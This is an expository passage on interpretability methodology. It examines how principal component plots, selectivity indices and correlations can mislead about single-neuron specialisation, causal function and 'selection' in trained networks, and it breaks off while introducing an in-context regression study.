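# What principal component projections and correlations can show about neuron specialisation in deep networks

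## What it means to say that a neuron specialises or is selected

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Researchers often find single neurons in trained networks that seem to have a specific job. One responds to curves, another to dog snouts, and another to whether a film review is positive. This is usually called specialisation. Much of the evidence for it comes from plotting a layer's activity with principal component analysis, a method that reduces many-dimensional data to the few directions along which the data vary most, and from correlations between a neuron's behaviour and some outcome, such as the network's answer. Some researchers go further and say that training selected certain neurons for their jobs. How far plots and correlations can support these claims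 depends on exactly what is being claimed.

A layer computes

h = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice of φ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The result h is the layer's activation vector, and a neuron is one entry in it. With 512 neurons, every input becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each neuron is one of the axes.

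The weights start out random. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. No step assigns a role to a neuron, so if neurons end up with specialised roles, that needs explaining.

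### Three claims about one neuron

A neuron in an image classifier might have an average activation of 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.3 on all other pictures. The tuning claim, that this neuron responds mainly to dogs, is then true. But if every weight leading out of the neuron is zero, its activity cannot affect the network's output, so the function claim, that the network depends on this neuron to recognise dogs, is false. The selection claim is that some property in which the neurons differed beforehand caused this one, and not others, to gain a role in training. That claim is also false, because this neuron has no role. Its preference for dogs may be an accident of the random weights it started with.

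That neuron is invented, but a well-known real one resembles it. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network they had trained to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a later experiment in which Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron and saw minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos call the effects of that removal "equivocal" and caution that several neurons may carry the same information, in which case removing any one of them does little. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that the network needs this particular neuron, but it leaves open whether the network uses the information the neuron encodes.

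Tuning is the easiest of the three to put a number on. The class selectivity index, which Leavitt and Morcos take from earlier work by Morcos and colleagues, compares a neuron's average response to its favourite class with its average response to all the others:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

For the dog neuron this gives (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Scores stay within this range because the ReLU prevents negative activations. A tiny constant added to the denominator avoids division by zero when a neuron never activates. In convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter across the whole image, the "neuron" is the filter's map of responses, averaged into one number per image.

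The index can be low even when a neuron carries a good deal of information about class. If a neuron fires at 0.9 for five classes out of ten and stays at zero for the other five, it splits the classes perfectly in half, but its index is only (0.9 − 0.4) / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.38, lower than the dog neuron's. The index also ignores scale, so average responses of 0.009 and 0.003 score 0.5 as well. And because the favourite class is defined as the one with the highest average response, a neuron that responds at random will score a little above zero on any finite set of images.

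### Observing and intervening

The selectivity index uses only observations of the network running. A claim about a neuron's function is about what would happen if somebody changed something, so observation alone cannot show whether it is true.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Suppose the activations h at one layer predict whether the model will refuse, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is the refusal. A researcher can then say that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer causes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both. To test for an effect, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value h̃, written do(h := h̃), leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares p(y | do(h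 := h̃)) with p(y). If they differ, intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test. Joshi and colleagues warn that this result does not show that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result would generalise to new kinds of prompt.

The two quantities can differ widely, as they do for the dog neuron. The network labels images "dog" unusually often when they raise the neuron's activation to 0.9, but setting its activation to 0.9 on every image doesn't change any of the labels.

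Researchers can do this sort of experiment more cleanly on a network than on a brain. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). Setting a neuron to zero means replacing one coordinate of H₂ with zero and computing Y from the result. The input and the intervention together determine the output.

Observation alone can find apparent structure in a network that has not been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Those correlations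 are weak and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. But a simple classifier could also predict sentiment from the activations with some success, because the activations of a random network still carry much of the information in a review's words.

Testing the selection claim requires another kind of intervention. The claim is about how a neuron acquired its role, so the experiment must change the property that supposedly determined that role, before or during training. Switching off a neuron after training is too late because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, it shows the effect of removing a neuron from a network that was trained with that neuron present, but cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place.

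### What selection requires

The term "selection" comes from biology, and philosophers of biology have worked out what a claim of selection requires. In *Selection Type Theories*, Darden and Cain (1989) describe a pattern common to natural selection and similar processes. Individuals vary in some property P and share an environment in which P affects how they fare, and having P causes individuals to do better than those without it. In a layer of neurons, P might be the size of a neuron's starting weights, or a slight initial tendency to respond more strongly to dogs. The environment would be the training data and the error measure, and doing better would mean coming to influence the network's output.

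Part of this pattern can occur without the rest. Darden and Cain imagine toads with tongues of different lengths. Longer tongues reach further, but if insects are plentiful, every toad eats enough and no selection takes place. Unequal outcomes are not enough for selection either, since some variants spread through a population by luck. Unequal outcomes are called sorting, whatever their cause, and selection is one possible cause. Sorting is common in neural networks, where some neurons nearly always end up mattering more than others. Anyone who calls that selection needs to say what P was and give evidence that P made the difference.

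Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, adds that being reinforced is not the same as being reinforced *over* something else. Only the latter is selection, and it requires individuals that affect one another's chances. Rocks wearing away at different speeds on a beach are not undergoing selection, because what happens to one does not depend on the others. The kitten experiments of Hubel and Wiesel show how one might tell the difference. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. If a kitten spends its first months with one eye deprived of vision, most of those cells come to respond only to the other. Kittens raised in complete darkness, however, keep roughly the normal share of cells that respond to either eye. The deprived eye therefore lost its connections because the other eye was active, not simply through disuse.

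Neurons in a layer plausibly meet Garson's condition. They feed the same output, so once some of them have reduced the error, less error remains to drive changes in the others. It doesn't follow that this effect determines which function each neuron acquires.

So far this is selection only in a weak sense, because nothing reproduces. Darwinian selection, in the biologist Richard Lewontin's version as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, requires that individuals vary, that the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and that fitness be heritable. Copying with variation lets improvements build up over generations.

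Neuroscience has already had an argument about the difference. From 1978 Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain begins with a large repertoire of neuronal groups, each of 50 to 10,000 cells, which differ in their internal wiring but respond in some degree to the same stimuli. Experience then strengthens the groups that respond best. Edelman called this neural Darwinism. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, object that neuronal groups do not multiply, so they have no offspring to inherit anything. They do grant that the theory fits a much more general account of selection, due to George Price:

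w̄ Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is some trait of individual i, wᵢ is its fitness, and the bars mark averages. The covariance term is the part due to selection, and the last term is the part due to changes in the trait itself. The equation does not require reproduction, and Price thought it applied equally well to someone choosing a radio station by turning a dial. It can therefore be applied to neurons, but the covariance is an observed quantity and would be the same whether a neuron's trait caused its success or merely accompanied it.

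The lack of copying affects how well such a process can search for solutions. Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, argue that without it Edelman's scheme amounts to a set of separate hill-climbers, each changing itself by trial and error. Copying preserves the original when a variant turns out worse. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* replies that the theory needs only a repertoire to choose from, not a replicator. That seems right about the weak sense of selection, but it doesn't seem to justify the name "Darwinism".

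Two other complaints apply more directly to artificial networks. Darden and Cain note that Edelman never says which feature of a group's wiring makes it respond better, so he leaves P unspecified. Francis Crick remarked that a theory of "synaptic selection", in which useful connections get stronger, "would describe almost all theories of neural nets", and it would certainly describe gradient descent. Ordinary training adjusts weights in place and copies no neurons, so the claim that training selected a neuron can only be meant in the weak sense. Unless P is specified, that claim applies to every trained network.

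### Why single neurons might be special at all

All three claims assume that it makes sense to study individual neurons. An activation vector can be described along any set of axes, and sometimes the choice is arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and M⁻¹ is applied just before the next layer's weights, the model behaves identically even though every axis has changed its meaning, so the original axes have no special status.

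An elementwise nonlinearity breaks that symmetry. A ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which axes the ReLU acts along. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and they hold that it makes features (properties of the input that the network represents) somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons.

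This is only an incentive, and many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five features cannot each have their own axis in two dimensions, whichever axes are chosen. Similarly, in a real layer, a direction that combines forty neurons may separate dogs from everything else better than any one of those neurons does.

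## What a principal component projection can say about single neurons

Principal component analysis projects activation vectors onto new axes, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. For a 512-dimensional space, a plot of the first two axes shows as much of the variance as any two-dimensional linear projection can. The new axes usually run at an angle to the neuron axes, and the plot does not show that angle.

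To run the analysis, a researcher passes n inputs through the network, records the activations of the layer's d neurons, and subtracts each neuron's average. This gives a centred matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The first component is the unit vector v₁ that maximises the variance of the projected data Xv₁. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, equivalently defines the leading components as the axes that approximate the data in a few dimensions with the smallest squared error.

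One factorisation, the singular value decomposition, yields everything at once:

X = USVᵀ

Each column of V is a component, and its entries are the loadings, one per neuron. S is a diagonal matrix of values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and component k has variance s_k²/n. The columns of U have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and so do the columns of V. It follows that VᵀV = I, and multiplying the equation by V gives

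XV = US

Each row of US holds one input's scores, which are its positions along the components. The usual scatter plot shows the first two columns of US. The columns of V are also the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n, and the eigenvalues are the variances along the components. For small examples, it is easier to find the components from C.

### The same plot from different neurons

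Suppose the activations are rotated, so that X becomes XQ for some matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. Each new neuron is now a mixture of the old ones. Substituting the factorisation gives

XQ = USVᵀQ = US(QᵀV)ᵀ

The columns of QᵀV still have length 1 and lie at right angles, because (QᵀV)ᵀ(QᵀV) = VᵀQQᵀV = I. So XQ = US(QᵀV)ᵀ is a valid singular value decomposition of XQ, with the same U and S. The loadings have changed from V to QᵀV, but the scores are still US. The scores are determined except for the sign of each component, which is always arbitrary, and the choice of axes when two components have exactly the same variance. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) gives it as a standard property of the method that rotating the data rotates the directions and leaves the scores unchanged.

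The converse also holds. The full set of scores determines XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ, the matrix of inner products between every pair of activation vectors. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that XXᵀ = YYᵀ exactly when Y = XR for some rotation R. The scores therefore determine the activations only up to a rotation, and claims about a neuron's tuning depend on which rotation is the right one.

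A layer with two neurons illustrates this. Suppose neuron 1 carries a feature a, which is always +2 or −2, and neuron 2 carries an independent feature b, which is always +1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common. Rotating this layer by 45 degrees gives one neuron with activation (a − b)/√2 and another with activation (a + b)/√2.

| Features (a, b) | Specialised neurons | Rotated neurons | Scores in either layer |
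|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, +1) | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | (2, 1) |
| (+2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2.12, 0.71) | (2, −1) |
| (−2, +1) | (−2, 1) | (−2.12, −0.71) | (−2, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−0.71, −2.12) | (−2, −1) |

In the specialised layer the covariance matrix is [[4, 0], [0, 1]], and the components are the two neurons. In the rotated layer it is [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], and the components are (0.71, 0.71), with variance 4, and (−0.71, 0.71), with variance 1. The first input then has scores 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12 = 2 and −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12 = 1, as before. Both layers give a plot of four points at the corners of a rectangle. Software might return (0.71, −0.71) for the second component, which would only flip the plot vertically.

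Yet each neuron in the first layer responds to a single feature, while each of the two neurons in the second responds to both, with four fifths of its variance coming from a and one fifth from b.

A ReLU layer cannot produce negative activations, so not every rotation of a real layer is possible, but a layer and a rotated version of it can still give the same plot. Adding 3 to every activation in the table makes both layers entirely positive, and centring removes the 3. The next layer can also undo the rotation, as with the word embeddings, so both layers can lead to the same output.

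If a researcher colours the points by class and sees two clean clusters, then the layer as a whole separates those classes along a direction of high variance. That is a real finding about the population. Whether any one neuron separates the classes is a question for the activations of that neuron. (Curves and clusters in these plots need separate caution, since even a random walk can produce smooth curves.)

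### What the loadings add

Loadings do change under rotation. The specialised layer has loadings (1, 0) and (0, 1), while every loading in the rotated layer is 0.71 or −0.71. But mixed neurons can also have sparse loadings, and specialised neurons can have dense ones, so loadings alone don't show whether neurons are specialised.

Take one neuron that responds only to dog snouts and another that responds only to floppy ears. The two tend to appear in the same photographs, so suppose the neurons' covariance matrix is

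C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives 1.5 × (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 0.5 × (1, −1). The components are therefore (0.71, 0.71), with 75 per cent of the variance, and (0.71, −0.71), with the other 25 per cent. Although each neuron is perfectly specialised, it contributes equally to both components. The strength of the correlation doesn't affect these loadings. Replacing 0.5 with 0.01 changes only the variances, to 1.01 and 0.99.

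This happens because components must lie at right angles, whether or not the features in the data are independent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, gives this as one reason components may not match a network's features. The survey also reports benchmarks in which principal components did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, but better than sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative, in some tests of locating features.

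The opposite error can occur when two independent features, each +1 or −1, are mixed at 45 degrees as before. The four activation vectors are (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Both neurons respond to both features, but each has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so C is the identity matrix. Every direction therefore has the same variance, and any two perpendicular axes are valid components. Given the identity matrix, software will typically return (1, 0) and (0, 1), which looks like perfect specialisation. With a slightly different sample of inputs, it might return any other pair. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* warns about such ties in general.

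Exact ties are rare in real data, but loadings can be sparse without them. If a neuron responds strongly to dogs, cars and printed text, and its activity is uncorrelated with that of every other neuron, one component will consist of that neuron alone. The calculation uses only the covariances between neurons, not what the neurons respond to, so the loadings are a poor guide to tuning.

In *The geometry of cognition*, a review of neuroscience research on neural populations, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) ask whether signals that occupy separate directions must come from separate groups of neurons. They describe recordings from a touch area of the cortex, taken while animals compared patterns of vibration. Sensory and categorical signals occupied nearly perpendicular directions. The researchers found these directions with a variant of principal component analysis that separates activity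 by task variable and does not force them to be perpendicular, so the near-right angle reflects the data. However, when they arranged the individual neurons by response profile, they found a continuum with no distinct clusters, so the separate directions did not correspond to separate groups of neurons.

Loadings are no better as evidence of what a neuron does. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks to move along a virtual track and stop at a reward zone, which had no cue on half the trials. Most components drew on many neurons, and most neurons contributed to several components. Neurons with similar loadings on the leading components could differ markedly in how much they affected the network's behaviour. Hawes and Nolan could predictably shift where the network stopped by manipulating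 fewer than 2 per cent of neurons if they chose them by their measured effects, but needed larger groups if they chose them by loading alone.

### Variance and importance

Researchers who look at only the first two or three components are also assuming that what varies most matters most. This assumption can fail in a ReLU layer. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because φ(10z) = 10φ(z) for a ReLU. The neuron's selectivity index also stays the same, but its variance becomes 100 times as large. In the specialised layer above, rescaling neuron 2 this way would raise its variance from 1 to 100 and move it from the second component to the first, without changing its role in the network.

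This happens naturally in large language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of such a model adds its output. A few of its coordinates take enormous values, often at particular positions in the text. In the middle layers of the ten models they examined, the first component accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, its share was about 97 per cent, but fell to about 4 per cent when the first position in each text was left out. Leaving it out had a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed above 99 per cent. A projection of these activations may therefore mostly show where a word stands in the text, or which words trigger the extreme values, and leaving out the first position does not fix this in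 every model.

High variance can thus come from something with little bearing on the question. The network may also need components with low variance. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the top components of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8. With 8 of the 768 components, which held about 95 per cent of the variance, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 components and about 99.9 per cent of the variance, it was still 145. These results are probably due in large part to the extreme values that Delisle and Tan describe, which inflate the percentages, and to errors that build up over several blocks. They still show that components holding 95 per cent of the variance can leave out most of what a language model needs to predict text.

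Hawes and Nolan give a cleaner example, because they disabled components one at a time. The sixth component of their network's activity accounted for only 4.1 per cent of the variance, but fixing it at zero cut performance on trials without a cue by 93 per cent. The third seemed unimportant until they changed the distribution of speeds at which the network moved. The leading components were also part of the mechanism. When Hawes and Nolan held the first two at values that normally corresponded to a position at or just before the reward zone, the network stopped all along the track. But looking only at the leading components would have missed other parts of the mechanism.

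*ICON decomposition* (2026) still makes this assumption. It presents a method for checking whether a network relies on unwanted shortcuts, and defines a concept's importance as its share of the variance in the network's activations.

### A network that computes two features equally well

In the examples so far, it is hard to say how important each component should be. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which two features matter equally by design. The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024).

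The network receives a list of zeros and ones and has two outputs. The easy output should repeat the value of one input. The hard output should be 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Even three of those four inputs together give no hint of the answer. After training, the network gets both outputs right on examples it has not seen. In a linear regression on the activations of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounts for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature for about 5 per cent.

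In a plot of the first two components, the points cluster according to the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible influence. The hard feature appears in the third component, so someone who saw only the plot might reasonably conclude that the network had learned one simple task. In networks with two, three or four easy features, the hard feature appears in the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. When the researchers kept only the first two components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

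The network can use a signal that accounts for only a small share of the variance, because the final layer can give that signal large weights. Each of the two outputs depends on one weighted sum of the 64 activations, so only two directions in activation space affect the outputs. Principal component analysis does not use the final layer's weights. The researchers confirmed that the network used both signals by shifting the activations along the direction associated with one feature. This reversed the network's answer for that feature on every example and left the other answer unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller shift.

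Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part comes from how the researchers measured variance. A network can build up the hard answer from various intermediate combinations of the four inputs, and a regression on the final answer misses most of these. The gap closed completely when the researchers counted every pattern of the four inputs and also trained the hard feature first. The 5 per cent is therefore the share of variance that tracks the answer, and the share involved in working it out is larger. The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Some ResNet image networks gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn, and with certain training settings the simple networks slightly favoured the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming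 that it favours the easy feature.

The problem remains when we look at single neurons. Most of the 64 neurons responded to the easy feature, and it explained more of the activity than the hard feature did even in most of the neurons that carried information about the hard one. By any ordinary measure of tuning, these would count as "easy" neurons. Lampinen and colleagues point out that an analysis might group them with neurons that carry only the easy feature, or discard them for being mixed. Similarly, in the two-neuron example, the larger feature accounts for four fifths of each rotated neuron's variance, yet the smaller feature is fully present in the layer.

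In one training run from the 2024 experiments, the neurons that ended up with the most variance for the hard feature were those that had started with the most for the easy one. This could be selection, with an early response to the easy feature making a neuron more likely to learn the hard one. It could also be an effect of weight size, because a neuron with large weights tends to carry more variance for every feature throughout training, and the learning curves for individual neurons show raw variance without dividing by each neuron's total. One run with 64 neurons is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the researchers don't present the pattern as evidence of selection.

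Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme example of how little a system's activity can reveal about its computation. Each step produces an encrypted result that, once decrypted, matches the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation. The internal states are unreadable by design without the key, so a projection of them would presumably show nothing of interest. Nobody suggests that trained networks encrypt their activations, but the example shows that a system can use a feature without carrying it in any form that a plot or a linear method would reveal. A plot that doesn't show a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

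### The order in which components develop

In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) draw the stronger conclusion that principal components, "not individual neurons, constitute the natural basis" for understanding how visual features develop. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, then projected the activations from every earlier epoch (one pass through the training images) onto the principal components of the finished network. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch, while those with less variance took longer, and some did not settle until the last epochs. Individual neurons had no such order, with no clear division between early and late developers. Chen and Bonner presented the work as a conference poster, and the published abstract gives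 neither the size of the effects nor the measure of how developed a component was.

The order among components fits what some theories of learning predict. For instance, the AI company Imbue describes a simplified linear model of learning without labels in which the network's representation gains dimensions one step at a time. Chen and Bonner's result would extend this pattern to a nonlinear network trained with labels.

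The contrast with neurons is harder to interpret. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the network learns feature a in the first epoch and feature b in the tenth. In the specialised layer, one neuron develops early and the other late. In the rotated layer, the two neurons develop together, both reaching 80 per cent of their final variance in the first epoch and gaining the rest in the tenth. In both layers, one component develops early and the other late, because applying the same rotation to the neurons at every epoch doesn't change how the components develop. The orderly development of components is therefore not evidence for or against neurons, and the case against neurons rests entirely on their own lack of order.

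That lack of order does rule something out. If each neuron in ResNet-50 carried one feature, and the network learned those features at very different times, some neurons should have developed well before others. But one would expect much the same lack of order from almost any set of axes other than the components. The variance of neuron j is

var(j) = Σ_k λ_k V_jk²

where λ_k is the variance of component k, and the squared loadings V_jk² add up to 1. A neuron's variance is thus a weighted average of the component variances. Principal component analysis produces the widest possible range of variances, and every other set of perpendicular axes has a narrower one. If directions with more variance settle sooner, a neuron that mixes many of them will settle at an average pace, and so will its neighbours.

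A fairer comparison would start by ranking the neurons in the same way as the components, by their variance in the finished network, and asking whether the high-variance ones developed first. Given that Chen and Bonner saw no clear distinction between early and late neurons, this may not turn up much. The more useful comparison is with randomly rotated axes, which also average over many components. If random axes show as little order as the neurons do, then the neurons are no better than arbitrary axes in this respect, which would be worth knowing. If the neurons differ from one another more than random axes do, some of the developmental order lies along the neurons after all. (Random rotation can also serve as a formal test of whether the neuron axes are special.)

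Training noise could also explain the order in which components settle. Weights fluctuate throughout training, usually less towards the end. Suppose that at some late epoch these fluctuations add independent noise of variance ε along every direction. The correlation between a component's scores at that epoch and its final scores is then √(λ/(λ + ε)), where λ is the component's final variance. With ε = 1, a component of variance 100 has a correlation of 0.995 and looks finished, while a component of variance 1 has a correlation of 0.71 and still seems to be developing. As the noise shrinks, components settle in order of variance, even if the network has learned nothing new. Neurons settle together because their variances are similar. Whether this explains any of Chen and Bonner's result depends on how they measured development. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because networks learn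 a great deal in the early epochs.

Even if the order is entirely real, it doesn't justify Chen and Bonner's suggestion that components should be the primary unit of analysis. Early in training, the snout and ear neurons might respond equally to anything that looks like a dog, and only later specialise in snouts and ears respectively. The component (0.71, 0.71) would then develop early and (0.71, −0.71) late, while each neuron would gain 75 per cent of its final variance in the first stage and the rest in the second. As in ResNet-50, the components would develop in order while the neurons developed together. But in the finished layer, the neurons would correspond to snouts and ears, and neither component would.

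## Curves and clusters that appear without specialisation

Researchers also run principal component analysis on a network's weights or outputs saved at different moments in training, with one point for each moment. The points form a path, often a smooth arc that heads one way and later turns. Purely random movement produces the same arc, so the turn alone does not show a change in what the network is learning.

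### Why a random walk looks purposeful

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the method does to a random walk. The walk starts at zero and adds a random step at each moment:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

The steps ξ_t are independent and average zero, and we can scale them to have an average squared length of 1. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost exactly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is almost exactly |t − s|. Every such walk therefore has almost the same distances between its points. Since the scores depend only on those distances, the plots are also almost the same, apart from flips.

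For a long walk of n steps, the score on component k at time t is

score_k(t) = √(2λ_k/n) cos(πkt/n), where λ_k = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)])

and λ_k is the sum of the squared scores along that component. The score on component 1 moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while the score on component 2 goes out and comes back. If θ = πt/n, then cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola. Component 3 against component 1 gives an S-shaped curve. Mathematicians call such figures, traced by two oscillations at right angles, Lissajous curves.

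The variances follow from the same formula. When k is small compared with n, cos(πk/n) is close to 1 − π²k²/(2n²), so λ_k is close to n²/(π²k²). The variance thus falls as 1/k². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k has a share of

(1/k²) / (π²/6) = 6/(π²k²)

The first principal component of a random walk in many dimensions captures about 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. A researcher could truthfully report that two dimensions capture three quarters of the variance, even if the walk moved equally in thousands of directions. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the results matched the formulas closely. The distribution of the steps hardly matters, as long as they average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

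The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* shows that the effect grows with dimension. Plotted this way, a random walk still looks random in five dimensions but looks deliberate in 500. The post describes a similar curve that its author once took for a hidden bias in a sampling experiment. It also describes plots with one point per network layer, in which people read the arc as two behaviours, one growing with depth and one peaking in the middle layers, although the first two components of a random walk have the same form.

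Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared the theory with real training. They recorded the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50-v2 at every step during three stretches of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end of training. The variances mostly followed the random-walk pattern, but the first component had more than its predicted share, especially near the end, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction. The paths from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. A simple linear classifier came to behave more like a random walk with a pull towards a central point, which moves freely at first and then wanders at a roughly fixed distance from the centre once the pull balances the noise.

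ResNet-50-v2 was learning, since it eventually classified 71 per cent of the validation images correctly. *The purposeful drunkard* treats a random walk as a sign that a process has learned nothing, which seems too strong given this example. The arc is compatible with both learning and random drift, so it isn't evidence for either.

### Smoothness and small delays

The steps don't need to be random. Signals that change smoothly over time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another, also give components that oscillate, whether or not anything in the data does. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) deals with such signals, and Dyer and Kording discuss it in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023). The reason is much the same as for the random walk. If the similarity between two moments depends mainly on the gap between them, the components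 are close to sine and cosine waves. Dyer and Kording conclude that very different data sets can have similar components, so a given result fits many possible explanations. In a neural network, the smoothness might come from checkpoints saved close together, from layers that each add only a little to the layer before, or from test images that rotate an object a few degrees at a time.

Small delays between neurons create another artefact. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, consider neurons that all carry one signal z(t), each with its own strength a_i and a small shift in time τ_i. The response of neuron i is approximately

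a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. There is only one signal, but the analysis finds a component that looks like z and another that looks like z′. If z is a bell-shaped bump, and the shifts typically equal half its standard deviation, the spurious component has roughly a tenth of the variance of the real one. Kobak and colleagues suspect that this explains some decision-related components in their monkey recordings, which look like derivatives of one another. The researchers who made those recordings had pooled neurons from many sessions, so small differences in timing were inevitable.

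Something similar could easily happen in training. Suppose every neuron in a layer follows the same S-shaped learning curve, but some are slightly ahead of others. One principal component will then rise and fall midway through training, when learning is fastest, and the early and late neurons will have loadings of opposite signs on it. This might look like a temporary stage of learning with two opposed groups of neurons, although the neurons differ only in timing.

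Comparing the data with a shuffled version, as a commenter on the LessWrong post suggests, does not catch such artefacts, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that causes them. If we shuffle each coordinate of the 10,000-dimensional walk separately across time, no component has even 1 per cent of the variance. The original walk's 61 per cent then looks highly significant, although the walk is random.

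Researchers who look for rhythms in human attention have met the same problem. In *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* (2022), comparisons with data shuffled in time gave false positives. A better method generated surrogate data from an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the values just before it, as in the real series. In simulations this avoided the false positives and still detected genuine rhythms, provided they were strong and fast enough. The equivalent for a training path would be a random walk with the same step sizes, drift and momentum as the real one. (Series that trend over time also tend to correlate with one another for no good reason, which matters for claims about how neurons acquire their roles.)

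### A turning point with independent support

Some turning points are real. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict numbers from examples. Each input was a series of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the entries of x plus some noise. The network was not given the weights and had to use the earlier pairs to predict each y. Each network was trained on only M different sets of weights, so it could do well either by memorising those sets or by learning ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any weights.

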